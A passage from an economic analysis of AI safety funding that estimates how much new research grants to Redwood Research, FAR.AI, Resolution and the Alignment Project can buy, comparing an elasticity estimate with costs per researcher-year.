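The annual growth rate is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured the baseline for defensive AI. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* estimates that investment in AI safety companies rose from about $369 million in 2024 to $626 million in 2025. This estimate comes from a seller of market research, and the companies mostly test and monitor AI models, which is only one part of defensive AI. The number of deals rose much less, by 25 percent, from 20 to 25. If research also grows by 25 percent a year, doubling the market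 would raise its growth to about 32 percent a year over the first two years, with a range of 27 to 44 percent.

Competition could increase the response. In Tsoy's model, companies that build products on an AI system generally pay for more safety when they compete with each other, and the provider can charge more for a safer system. A government could strengthen this effect by buying from several suppliers, or weaken it by signing a single long contract.

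Defensive grants may also produce more research than the general estimate implies, because the elasticity is probably higher for tasks that a computer can score. Checking this requires knowing who received the money, but the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Without that list, outsiders can't estimate how much of the work is new.

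### Checking the estimate against costs

Dividing a grant by the cost of a researcher-year gives a rough check that doesn't use an elasticity. Estimates of that cost range from about $300,000 to $2.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, so $300,000 is a low estimate that leaves out most overheads. The 2023 estimate of the full cost of a safety researcher at a large developer was about $500,000. Tunguz, an investor, puts pay at leading AI companies above $500,000 and computing at about $2 million per employee, or about $2.5 million in total. Much of that computing serves customers, so $2.5 million is an upper limit for research.

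| Grant or programme | Amount | Researcher-years at $300,000 | At $500,000 | At $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, over two years | $70 million | 233 | 140 | 28 |
| Resolution, unconditional part | $108 million | 360 | 216 | 43 |
| FAR.AI, commitments made in 2025 | $30 million | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Alignment Project | $36 million (£27 million) | 121 | 72 | 14 |

Redwood's grant would pay for 70 people a year at $500,000 each, but Redwood had only 10 people in the 2025 headcount. Either Redwood will grow very quickly or much of the money will go on computing. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing, so a cost well above $500,000 per person is more realistic for it.

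The other two need different adjustments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the money will also pay to bring new people into the field, which isn't research itself but may lead to it later. The AI Security Institute's 60 Alignment Project awards would each fund 1.2 researcher-years at $500,000 per researcher-year, but university researchers usually cost less, so the real number should be higher.

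For the whole field, dividing funding by the cost per researcher gives a much higher estimate of growth than the elasticity does. An extra $1 billion a year, roughly the increase in foundation giving between 2025 and 2026, would pay for 2,000 researchers at $500,000 each. An elasticity of 0.45 implies that the same $1 billion would eventually add only 210 to 340 researchers, at $3 million to $5 million each, if the field starts with 620 technical staff and total spending of $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

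Part of this gap exists because funding pays for more than technical researchers. Recorded spending in 2025 was already $1.0 million to $1.8 million per listed technical researcher, because it included policy work, training, computing and grants that cover later years. New funding will probably be divided similarly. Rising salaries and a shortage of experienced people also make each additional researcher more expensive than the average one.

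The headcount may explain much of the rest. If 2,000 people do alignment research, rather than the 620 on the list, the same elasticity gives 670 to 1,110 extra researchers, at $0.9 million to $1.5 million each. There should be enough beginners to fill those posts, since AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. But most graduates will need several years and a good mentor before they can lead a project, so dividing a budget by a salary will usually greatly overstate how much research the money can produce in its first two years.
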